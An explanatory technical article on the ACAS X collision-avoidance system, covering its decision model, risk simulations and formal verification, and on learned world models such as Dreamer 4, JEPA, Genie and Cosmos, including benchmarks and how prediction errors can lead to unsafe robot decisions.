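The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) has a task narrow enough for engineers to write its world model by hand. It tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu and sXu are for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

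The US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting ACAS X in the early 2010s as a successor to TCAS, the system already on large airliners. TCAS applies hand-written rules to a single predicted future, in which both aircraft fly straight on and the pilot responds to an advisory after five seconds. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb, but they descended on a controller's instruction, while the other crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The rules did not account for a pilot doing the opposite of the advisory, so TCAS never reversed the second crew's advisory. ACAS X considers many possible futures and assigns a probability to each.

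### The model

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the model as a Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. For airliners it has these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| State | The intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation |
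| Actions | Sixteen vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more", and no advisory |
| Random behaviour | Accelerations of the intruder, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the delay before the pilot responds |
| Costs | A large cost for a near mid-air collision, and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory |

A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The designers model the pilot's delay with a geometric distribution, so in each second, a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding.

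The time variable keeps the state small. Vertical advisories don't change horizontal motion, so the designers reduce distance, direction and speed to the number of seconds until the aircraft are close horizontally. The state must also include the previous advisory because the penalty for a reversal depends on it. ACAS Xu also issues turn advisories, which require seven variables: range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

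### From the model to a table of advisories

ACAS X doesn't run rollouts in flight. Its designers use dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of the potential collision and works backwards, to compute the expected cost of every action in every state. With $\tau$ seconds left, the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_\tau(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(s',a')$$

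Here $c$ is the immediate cost, and the sum is the average cost of the next states, assuming the system takes the best action in each.

For example, suppose we measure altitude in blocks and give a penalty of 100 if both aircraft are in the same block when the time runs out. Each second of advised climb adds a penalty of 1 and raises the aircraft one block with probability 0.8, and no blocks or two blocks with probability 0.1 each. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.8 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.1 each. An advised descent has the same penalty and probabilities as a climb, but moves the aircraft down.

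| Seconds left | Same block: wait | Same block: climb | One block above: wait | One block above: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.18 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

The first row follows from the probabilities, and each later row uses the lowest costs from the row above. With two seconds left, climbing from the same block has an expected cost of 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.9. With four seconds left, waiting has a lower expected cost than climbing even though the aircraft are level, because they may drift apart and there is still time to climb if they don't. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports the same kind of delay in its optimised advisories. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since the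 TCAS rules contain nothing like it.

The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the table, which took up about 300 megabytes, in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The computation is feasible because the method solves each state once instead of following every possible trajectory.

Every second in flight, the system uses noisy sensor readings to estimate the probability of each possible state. It weights the costs in the table by these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. The table was calculated as if the system will know future states exactly, so its costs don't reflect the value of waiting for a better sensor reading. In flight, the system also adds costs set by the designers for matters outside the model, such as a penalty for advising a descent near the ground.

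### Estimating the risk

A table that is optimal for a simple model may do badly in real traffic, so the developers tested it against other models and data. They replayed over 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. These records contain too few near collisions to estimate risk well, so the developers also used an encounter model, which generates artificial encounters with the same statistics as real traffic.

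To build the encounter model, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which are probability models of how variables depend on one another. One network samples the starting positions and speeds, and it captures patterns such as higher aircraft flying faster. The other samples the changes from one step to the next. The model samples the two paths together if air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, because their instructions tend to link the paths. For aircraft that fly by sight without such contact, it samples each path separately.

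The developers run these encounters with and without the system and compute the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}$$

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported risk ratios of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. The second is 46 per cent lower, although their text gives the improvement as both 47 and 54 per cent. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) when both did and their pilots responded. A risk ratio therefore depends heavily on the mix of encounters and on how pilots behave.

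If near collisions occur in one simulated encounter in a billion, plain simulation needs billions of runs to estimate their rate. Researchers can instead generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one proportionally less weight, so an encounter drawn a thousand times too often counts a thousandth as much. Flight tests can't replace these simulations. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, enough to find errors in the simulator but far too few to measure such small risks.

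ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one kind of traffic, approaches to parallel runways. It issued 2,783 more advisories there because the model behind the table did not include aircraft that fly close together on purpose. This showed up because the tests covered such approaches separately. But developers also used these tests to adjust the penalties repeatedly, so the final scores are weaker evidence than scores on new encounters would have been.

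### Proving that an advisory is safe

A risk ratio is an average, so it can be good even when the advice is bad in some situations. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers to find such situations. They wrote a second world model, a hybrid system that combines discrete events, such as advisories, with differential equations for continuous motion.

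The model has no probabilities, but it makes strong assumptions. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts. The pilot's own aircraft keeps its horizontal course and speed. The system has exact values for every position and speed. The pilot starts to comply within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, these limits become three seconds and a third of gravity. The pilot may do anything within these limits, so the model is nondeterministic, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for modelling people.

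Because horizontal motion is straight, Jeannin and colleagues could reduce the three-dimensional encounter to a vertical plane. For a climb advisory, they then worked out the lowest path the pilot may fly. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed $v$ and accelerates at $a$ until it reaches the advised speed $v_f$, its height after $t$ seconds is

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v_f - v)/a \\ v_f t - (v_f - v)^2/(2a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

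Every path that complies with the advisory is at or above this one, so the advisory is safe if the intruder always stays either more than 100 feet below this path or more than 500 feet to the side of it.

Suppose the aircraft is level and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if an intruder at the same altitude needs longer than that to come within 500 feet. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the time needed rises to 10.6 seconds. But the model also allows the pilot to climb or descend during the delay, with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity. In the worst case the aircraft dives and then has to recover, and the time needed rises to about 30 seconds. Few pilots would dive just after hearing an advisory to climb, but a sound abstraction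 requires this caution.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, which checks every step of a proof by computer, to prove that no near collision can happen at any later time if every advisory meets this condition when the system issues it. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such conditions automatically.

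### Checking the table

The theorem covers any system whose advisories meet the condition, so Jeannin and colleagues then checked whether those of ACAS X do. They tested all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values for which run 13, a version of the table, determines an advisory. With a three-second delay, 2.3 per cent of them, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the advisory failed the condition but another would have passed. The other 97.7 per cent weren't necessarily safe, because they include situations in which no advisory passes.

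In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet a second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they cross altitudes while still well apart horizontally and do not collide. But the pilot receives an advisory from the table not to climb. The aircraft levels off 155 feet above its starting height, and about 22 seconds after the advisory the intruder passes only 66 feet below it. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to poor estimates of the horizontal timing, the variable that had made the model small, and the developers set about improving it.

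Many other counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed its advice a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved a second theorem for advisories that a later advisory can still correct. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained under this more lenient condition, depending on the assumed delay and accelerations. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. ACAS X can't advise a descent fast enough to get out of the way, and by the time it can reverse the advice, it is too late to climb. An immediate "do not descend" would prevent the near collision.

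Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the points they checked, so an advisory can be best between points without being best at any of them. They also left out sensor error, intruders with their own collision-avoidance systems, and the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption of a passive intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

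The results also support using an evaluator that is independent of the system it judges. Jeannin and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis checked a decision process based on the designers' own, and so shared many of its assumptions. Their own continuous model had different weaknesses, so it could expose the timing error. The developers' simulations had independently found a similar error, so the proof did not replace ordinary testing.

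### Neural networks in place of the table

The ACAS X tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers proposed training neural networks to imitate them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) cites a thousandfold reduction in storage with comparable performance in simulation. The best-known version, for ACAS Xu, uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. The networks score five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

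These networks became a standard test for tools that prove properties of neural networks. Katz and colleagues give a typical example of such a property, that a network always recommends an upward advisory when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 problems of this type for the ACAS Xu networks. *Prophecy* (2025) instead extracts rules that describe which neuron values lead to each advisory.

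Both kinds of work concern the network's outputs and do not establish that the aircraft avoid colliding. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that, to show this, a verifier must include the aircraft's motion and follow the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by dividing the possible states into cells and working backwards from collisions. When they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also occur in the original system without cells. Their result applies to the compressed version of an early prototype, not to the lookup table.

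*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the theorem of Jeannin and colleagues to networks that issue vertical advisories. If every output meets the proved condition, the theorem guarantees that the resulting motion is safe, so the verifier only has to examine the network. This method proved "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe over unlimited time, in about 20 minutes each. It also found an unsafe case in which the network advised a descent after earlier advising a climb. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the closed-loop theorem to test methods that carry a proof from one version of a model to another. One version of the safety condition is easy to prove but slow to check, while the other can be checked fast enough for use on a real aircraft.

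### Why the model works here, and where it fails

The airliner model needs only five variables, and simple mechanics limits where an aircraft can be a minute from now. Radar provides plenty of data on normal traffic, and ACAS X broadcasts each advisory, so researchers can keep looking for problems after deployment. Regulators require pilots to put a collision advisory ahead of a controller's instructions, and require controllers to stop giving conflicting ones, so both have been trained to behave roughly as the model assumes. The same mechanics applies to private flying, but Katz and colleagues put its rate of mid-air collisions at 160 times that of airliners. They attribute the difference to factors including crowded airspace near small airports, reliance on sight and a lack of collision-avoidance equipment.

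Several of these assumptions fail for drones. Many drones can't climb fast enough to follow the advisories designed for airliners, so the drone versions also use turns. Turns are harder to coordinate. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend, but whether two aircraft should turn the same way or opposite ways depends on how they are approaching each other. Drones may also meet gliders and other aircraft without transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. Detecting these aircraft takes radar or cameras, whose errors are harder to model. For new types of aircraft, there may be too few recorded flights to fit an encounter model, in which case the designers have to rely on expert judgment.

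Delays and sensor errors can make even the airliner model give poor advice. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best action with less than five seconds left is to issue no advisory, since it would come too late. But a pilot who reacts in two seconds might have avoided the collision if warned. The real model allows for a range of delays, but the quality of its advice depends on how accurate the probabilities it assigns to them are. Weighting states by probability also helps with a noisy sensor if the system models the noise realistically. Errors in the measured direction of an intruder persist from one reading to the next, so several readings that agree may all be wrong.

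Adding a third aircraft also causes problems. ACAS X computes costs for each intruder separately and chooses the action whose highest cost across the intruders is lowest. In an illustration by Katz and colleagues, two intruders are equally close on either side, so turning either way could be equally bad, and the system advises no manoeuvre. Treating intruders separately keeps the table small, but it leaves out how they might respond to each other. Simply adding together models of separate domains would likewise leave out how the domains affect each other.

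## Learned simulators of physical environments

Engineers could write the ACAS X model by hand because five variables and some simple mechanics describe most of what matters when two aircraft meet. Too many things can happen when a robot clears a kitchen table for anyone to write them all down, so researchers train neural networks on recordings to predict what a camera will show after each action, then use the networks as simulators. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these trained black boxes as level 1 models. They cover far more situations than a table of advisories does, but no expert can read their assumptions, which are encoded in millions or billions of learned numbers.

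### From recordings to a simulator

Suppose the rainwater tank has a glass wall, a camera films it, and a log records when the drain is open. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers. A second network uses the recent lists and whether the drain is open to predict the list for the next image. A training program compares the prediction with what the camera recorded, adjusts the networks slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of short clips.

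Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the general form as

$$s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid h_t) \qquad p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The encoder $q_\theta$ turns the history $h_t$ of observations and actions into a latent state $s_t$, a compressed representation that the model uses in place of named facts. Here $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. The second expression is the transition model, extended to also predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_t$. In the hand-written tank model, the state is the water level. A learned state may spread the level over hundreds of numbers and mix it with information about the light on the glass, or may omit the level if it hardly affects the training error.

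Captions on the recordings can also reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. NVIDIA, which builds the Cosmos family of video models, describes a case in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). The captions on its robot videos described everything that happened in a clip, such as a gripper lifting a pair of slippers. A model could read the outcome from the caption and ignore the robot's movements, so NVIDIA rewrote the captions to describe only the initial scene.

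Learned simulators also accumulate errors during rollouts, because each prediction is based on earlier, slightly wrong ones. This does not happen in ordinary training, where the model is always given real history. Designers now deal with the problem by training models on imperfect histories.

### Latent-state models trained for control

Dreamer agents learn a latent state and then practise inside it. The latest version, Dreamer 4, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials and make tools from them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the mouse and keyboard actions, without any interaction with the game itself.

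Its encoder learns by filling in gaps. The training program hides up to 90 per cent of each image, and the encoder and a matching decoder have to restore it. The transition model then learns by removing noise. The program mixes the true next representation $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$, and the network $f_\theta$ has to recover the original from the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions $a$:

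$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1 \qquad \mathcal{L} = w(\tau)\,\lVert f_\theta(\tilde{z}, \tau, d, a) - z_1 \rVert^2$$

The signal level $\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data, and the weight $w(\tau)$ gives cleaner mixtures more influence in training. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps of size $d$. For steps larger than the smallest, the training target is the combined result of two steps half as long, so the network learns to take long steps accurately. It needs four steps per frame, while a comparable model needs 64. When an ordinary model was cut from 64 steps to four, its score on a standard measure of difference from real video rose from 306 to 875. With the new objective and a faster architecture, the score fell to 57, and the model generated 21 frames a second on one graphics processor.

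Once the world model works, Hafner and colleagues freeze it and improve the policy by trial and error inside it. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation. One added network predicts rewards, and another estimates the rewards still to come after the rollout ends. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per frame, so a reward 50 seconds later counts for 5 per cent of its full value. A penalty keeps the policy close to recorded human play, which limits how much it can exploit the model's errors.

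Two precautions guard against overoptimistic predictions. The transition model is not given the agent's task, so the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. At the stage when the policy learns mainly from recordings in which players succeeded, the transition model learns from an unselected sample, because training it mostly on successes would make it predict success too often.

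Human players attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulator, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator, they completed five, partly because it filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 can generate video of any length, but it takes in only the last 9.6 seconds. Anything out of view for longer may have changed when it reappears, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change even while visible.

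In the real game, the trained agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game. The same agent did worse before its imagined practice, which shows that such practice can transfer to the real environment. But the approach was still far from dependable long-range control, since the agent rarely completed the chain of some 20,000 actions that leads to diamonds.

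### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Most of the pixels in a video of a kitchen are irrelevant to moving a cup. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed while at Meta, therefore never generate images. With an encoder $E$ and a predictor $P_\theta$, the training error in its simplest form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P_\theta(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert$$

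The action changes only the predicted representation. An encoder can meet this objective by giving every image the same representation, which makes prediction perfect but useless. V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for robot control, avoids this by keeping its encoder fixed. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), the encoder first learned from over a million hours of internet video, and the predictor then needed only a small amount of robot data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, instead train another network to infer the action from the representations before and after it. If both representations of the tank were the same, this network couldn't tell whether the drain had been open.

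To control a robot, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and keeps those whose final representation is closest to that of the picture. It then samples again near the best ones. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the first action and plans again from a new camera image. Rollouts can be short because each new image replaces the predicted state with an observed one. *RoboJEPA* uses this procedure with predictors trained on many kinds of robot, and *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several models that work at increasingly coarse time scales, so that the top one can predict further ahead.

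Planning in this way is faster than planning with generated video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC, compared with about four minutes for generated video under similar conditions. Planning in this way is also accurate on small benchmarks, where Liu and colleagues report success rates of 100 per cent for moving between two rooms, 98 per cent for pushing a T-shaped block into place and 87 per cent for moving a cube with a simulated robot arm.

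The design has some safety gaps. It produces no images, so nobody can watch the future it predicts. A score based on the final picture also ignores what happens on the way, so a plan that swings the arm through the space where someone is standing can score as well as one that goes round them. The original predictor gives a single future with no probabilities, so it can't supply a risk estimate like the tank model's 0.1 for flooding. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a probabilistic version, which its inventors had so far studied only in theory and on toy problems.

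### Interactive video generators

The third design generates the images themselves, quickly enough for a person or an AI agent to act inside them. Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best known. The first Genie learned how to respond to controls by training on video with no record of anyone's actions. Genie 3, released in August 2025, produces 24 frames a second, each based on up to a minute of what came before, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains. Users move around with simple controls and type instructions to change the weather or add an object.

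Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, with sound, speaking characters and free-form edits while the simulation runs. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes how Gemini, Google's language model, monitors the scene, breaks a task into steps and checks that each has happened. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* gives the usable length as up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. That implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, although Google DeepMind originally described it as staying consistent for "multiple minutes". Details can still drift in longer simulations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. Google says Genie 4 simulates collisions and aerodynamics better, but the reports give no error rates. In one experiment, Genie 4 simulated steps that a Gemini model had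 planned for a robot, so that the robot's developers could rehearse them before trying them in reality.

NVIDIA publishes far more about Cosmos. *Cosmos 3* (2026) introduced a general video model with openly available weights, and *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* turns the model's smallest version into simulators. The simulator for two-armed robots takes 30 sets of arm and camera movements a second and returns video in chunks of eight frames. NVIDIA trained it in four stages. It first learned to remove noise from whole clips, with later frames visible, and then to predict each chunk from earlier frames only. Next it learned to do this in four passes instead of 35. In the last stage, it generated video from its own earlier output while two other networks estimated how its clips differed from realistic ones. The table gives the results for 30 robot clips. The quality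 score rates the video's appearance, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely its pixels match the real camera's recording. Higher is better for both.

| Stage | Passes | Quality score | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip in view | 35 | 73.4 | 13.5 |
| Only the past in view | 35 | 72.4 | 12.5 |
| Fewer passes | 4 | 72.4 | 11.8 |
| Continuing from its own output | 4 | 74.3 | 13.5 |

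Training the model on its own output recovered nearly everything lost through the two earlier changes, although NVIDIA altered other settings at the same time. On 232 other 30-second clips, the finished model reached 14.4 decibels, compared with 12.4 for the best rival. It also followed camera paths for 60 seconds. But 14.4 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 19 per cent of the full brightness range per pixel, so the real and simulated scenes differ visibly within half a minute. All these tests replayed recorded or prepared movements. NVIDIA says that contact between objects, task success and policies that react to the simulated images need separate evaluation.

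A second Cosmos simulator avoids some of these problems by leaving the physics to conventional software. That software tracks where every object is, and the video model only turns its plain output into realistic images. The transition model is therefore software that engineers wrote and can inspect. The video model can still draw an object wrongly, but the conventional software computes whether the object falls.

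### Accurate prediction without the mechanism

A model that predicts recorded data well may have learned how the environment works, or only what usually happens in the recordings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with directions through Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to continue them turn by turn. The transformers proposed legal turns nearly every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. A transformer trained on the shortest routes completed almost every trip without detours, but only about two thirds when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with detours.

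In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the same group (Vafa, Chang and colleagues) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A network can continue an ellipse without representing forces, but it would need them to predict what happens when a rocket pushes an asteroid. The test shows which rule the network learns most easily from a few examples, so a network might still contain the right law in a form this method doesn't reveal.

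Video models behave similarly. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators of several sizes on up to three million simple simulated clips of balls moving steadily, colliding or flying in an arc. For speeds and sizes within the training range, more data and larger networks made the errors very small. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and more data and larger networks did little to reduce them. The networks seemed to copy the most similar training clip. When a network trained on balls of one colour and squares of another was given a ball in the squares' colour, it turned the ball into a square.

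But both studies also found that more varied training data helped. In the taxi experiment, a network trained on random walks through the same streets coped with detours much better than the one trained on shortest routes. Random walks include turns that shortest routes leave out, so they reveal more of the map. When Kang and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar objects, increasing the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically abnormal videos from 67 to 10 per cent.

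Later work supports this more hopeful reading up to a point. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on videos from all three regions of Minecraft but gave it the players' actions for only one. In the other two, which have different scenery and materials, actions improved its pixel accuracy by 76 per cent as much as they did for a model trained with all the actions. Dreamer 4 had applied what it learned about the controls to regions for which it had not been given the players' actions. However, the test changed the scenery more than the physics, since walking and digging work in much the same way in all three regions.

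These results suggest that learned models acquire parts of the underlying mechanism when the training data vary enough to distinguish it from incidental patterns. Good predictions on data like the training set can't show whether a model has learned the mechanism.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain one way in which a model learns habits in place of effects. Training data usually come from a competent policy $\pi$, which prefers certain actions in each state. The recorded transitions then follow

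$$p_\pi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

and a model can fit them while ignoring the action. Suppose a caretaker always opened the tank's drain at level 8 or above and kept it closed below that. In the records, the water usually falls from level 8. A model that has learned only this will predict falling water even if we ask about holding, and it will miss the flood risk of 0.1. It has seen level 8 and it has seen holding, but never together.

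AnyGoal tests such cases. Nam and colleagues built eight variants of four standard tasks. In each variant, every position and action stays within the range of the training data, but their combinations are rare there. For example, in one training task an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, while in the variant it must reach a place without touching the block. The researchers confirmed from the data that each factor, taken alone, is familiar. They tested three JEPA models, two generative models, and simpler predictors that receive the true positions of all objects and so don't have to interpret images.

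| Model family | Moving through free space | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors given the true state | Planning as good as on the original task, or better | Planning consistently worse, and errors often 10 to 1,000 times larger |
| JEPA and generative models working from images | Planning can fail even when the predictors given the true state remain stable | Failures in both prediction and planning |

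The first row shows that vision is only part of the problem. When an agent moves through empty space, the effect of a step doesn't depend on where the block is, so the model can reuse what it has learned. When the agent pushes the block, the result depends on the position, angle and movement of both, and an unfamiliar combination can behave in ways the model hasn't learned. Nam and colleagues note that this problem can be manageable. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the training data have to cover combinations of only those few.

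The researchers also varied the models' input actions while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed least in regions where the expert had nearly always taken the same action, as the tank example would suggest. In the task of moving between rooms, every family predicted the variant more accurately than the original task, yet the image-based models planned worse. They warn against comparing JEPA and generative models by prediction error, because each family's error is measured in its own representation.

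A second benchmark, *AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), varies more than the first but is less demanding. It gives video generators a first frame and a written description of an action, then compares the result with a recording of what really happened. Its 1,103 recordings mostly show people handling everyday objects. In one, a person moves a marker wrapped in a towel. One variant changes the agent's side of the task by having the person take the marker out, and another changes the environment by replacing the towel with paper. There are 981 such pairs.

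Software first turns each video into a list of timed events. An event in the generated video matches one in the recording if the times overlap by at least half and a language model judges that the object, action, direction and outcome agree. Fidelity is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of events in the two videos, on a scale of 0 to 100. If the recording has three events, the generated video has four, and two of them match, Fidelity is 57. Stability compares the Fidelity $f$ of each variant $v_i$ with that of its original $o_i$:

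$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |f(v_i) - f(o_i)|}{\sum_i \left(f(v_i) + f(o_i)\right)}$$

The AxE score multiplies the two, since a model that is equally bad at everything would be perfectly stable. The lowest and highest scores in each group were:

| Model family | Fidelity | Timing alone | Stability | AxE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial generators | 12.2–13.0 | 49.7–52.9 | 0.42–0.55 | 5.1–7.1 |
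| Nine open generators | 1.5–10.1 | 38.8–52.0 | 0.03–0.39 | 0.04–4.0 |
| Seven generators that also follow a camera path | 0.7–4.5 | 31.0–46.1 | 0.00–0.42 | 0.00–1.1 |

The generators produced events at about the right times, but usually the wrong ones. The two Cosmos 3 models in the test reached a Fidelity of 2.8 and 1.5, although neither was one of the interactive simulators described above. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A sentence leaves much open, so a video may differ from the recording and still show something possible. Xu and colleagues checked the language model's scoring against people's judgments. The two agreed on 87 per cent of event pairs, and for nine models the ranking by Fidelity closely followed people's preferences. The ranking therefore deserves some trust, more than the absolute scores do. The benchmark has only ten pairs that change physical conditions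 such as friction, so it tests little of what would matter most for predicting accidents.

### What a visual score leaves out

In the same experiment, the generators ranked differently on appearance. Matrix-Game 2.0, an open generator with a Fidelity of only 2.7, got the highest score for physical common sense, 4.45 on a five-point scale. Wan 3.0, the commercial model with the highest Fidelity, got 4.04. The generator that followed the requested camera path most accurately had the lowest Fidelity. A video in which little happens can look plausible but be a poor prediction if the recording shows a glass falling off a table.

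In the Cosmos training stages, too, accuracy fell while quality held steady. Cutting the number of passes left the quality score at 72.4 but reduced agreement with the recording by more than half a decibel.

A generated video can closely match a recording and still omit something important for safety, because the score averages over pixels and harm does not depend on how many pixels an object fills. The Cosmos robot videos are 640 pixels wide and 352 high. Suppose a child's hand fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.18 per cent of the image, and the model replaces it with background that differs from the hand by half the brightness range. If everything else stays the same, the omission lowers a score of 14.4 decibels by about 0.05, which still leaves the model about two decibels above the next-best one.

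*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes four levels of evidence that such scores tend to mix together. Tests of the model measure its predictions, and tests of planning measure whether those predictions lead to the right choices. Tests of behaviour measure what happens when a system carries out those choices, and operational evidence comes from sustained use, including updates and recovery from faults. Visual quality is first-level evidence at best, and success at one level doesn't establish success at the next.

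### From a wrong prediction to an unsafe decision

The same survey, which draws on 163 works up to September 2026, describes how an error leads to harm. A source of risk distorts the latent state, then the predictions, then the estimated safety cost of a plan. This changes how the system ranks its plans, so it takes a different action, and harm follows. The outcome then enters the data that the system learns from next. Some failures skip steps, and some errors disappear partway through.

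A warehouse robot might have to choose between a 10-second route past a doorway and a 16-second route without one. Its planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second and 1,000 to a collision, so the short route is better only if the chance of a collision at the doorway is below 0.006. The actual chance is 0.02, which gives the short route an expected penalty of 30, so the robot should take the longer route.

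The data might be misleading because it was recorded at night, when nobody uses the doorway. The model then predicts a collision risk of 0.001, the short route appears to have a cost of 11, and the robot takes it. More night recordings would not help. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that coverage depends on whether the data shows the consequences of particular actions in particular situations, and that a dataset can show a place thousands of times without showing what happens when a robot drives through it at speed.

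Daytime recordings would fix this, but the latent state could still be wrong. For example, the robot may have seen a worker go through the doorway 20 seconds ago, but its latent state no longer includes her. A model with a memory as short as Dreamer 4's could easily make this mistake. Training can also make the mistake more likely if only fast deliveries are rewarded and collisions are rare in the data, because encoding who is behind a door then does very little to improve performance in training. The survey therefore distinguishes a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety.

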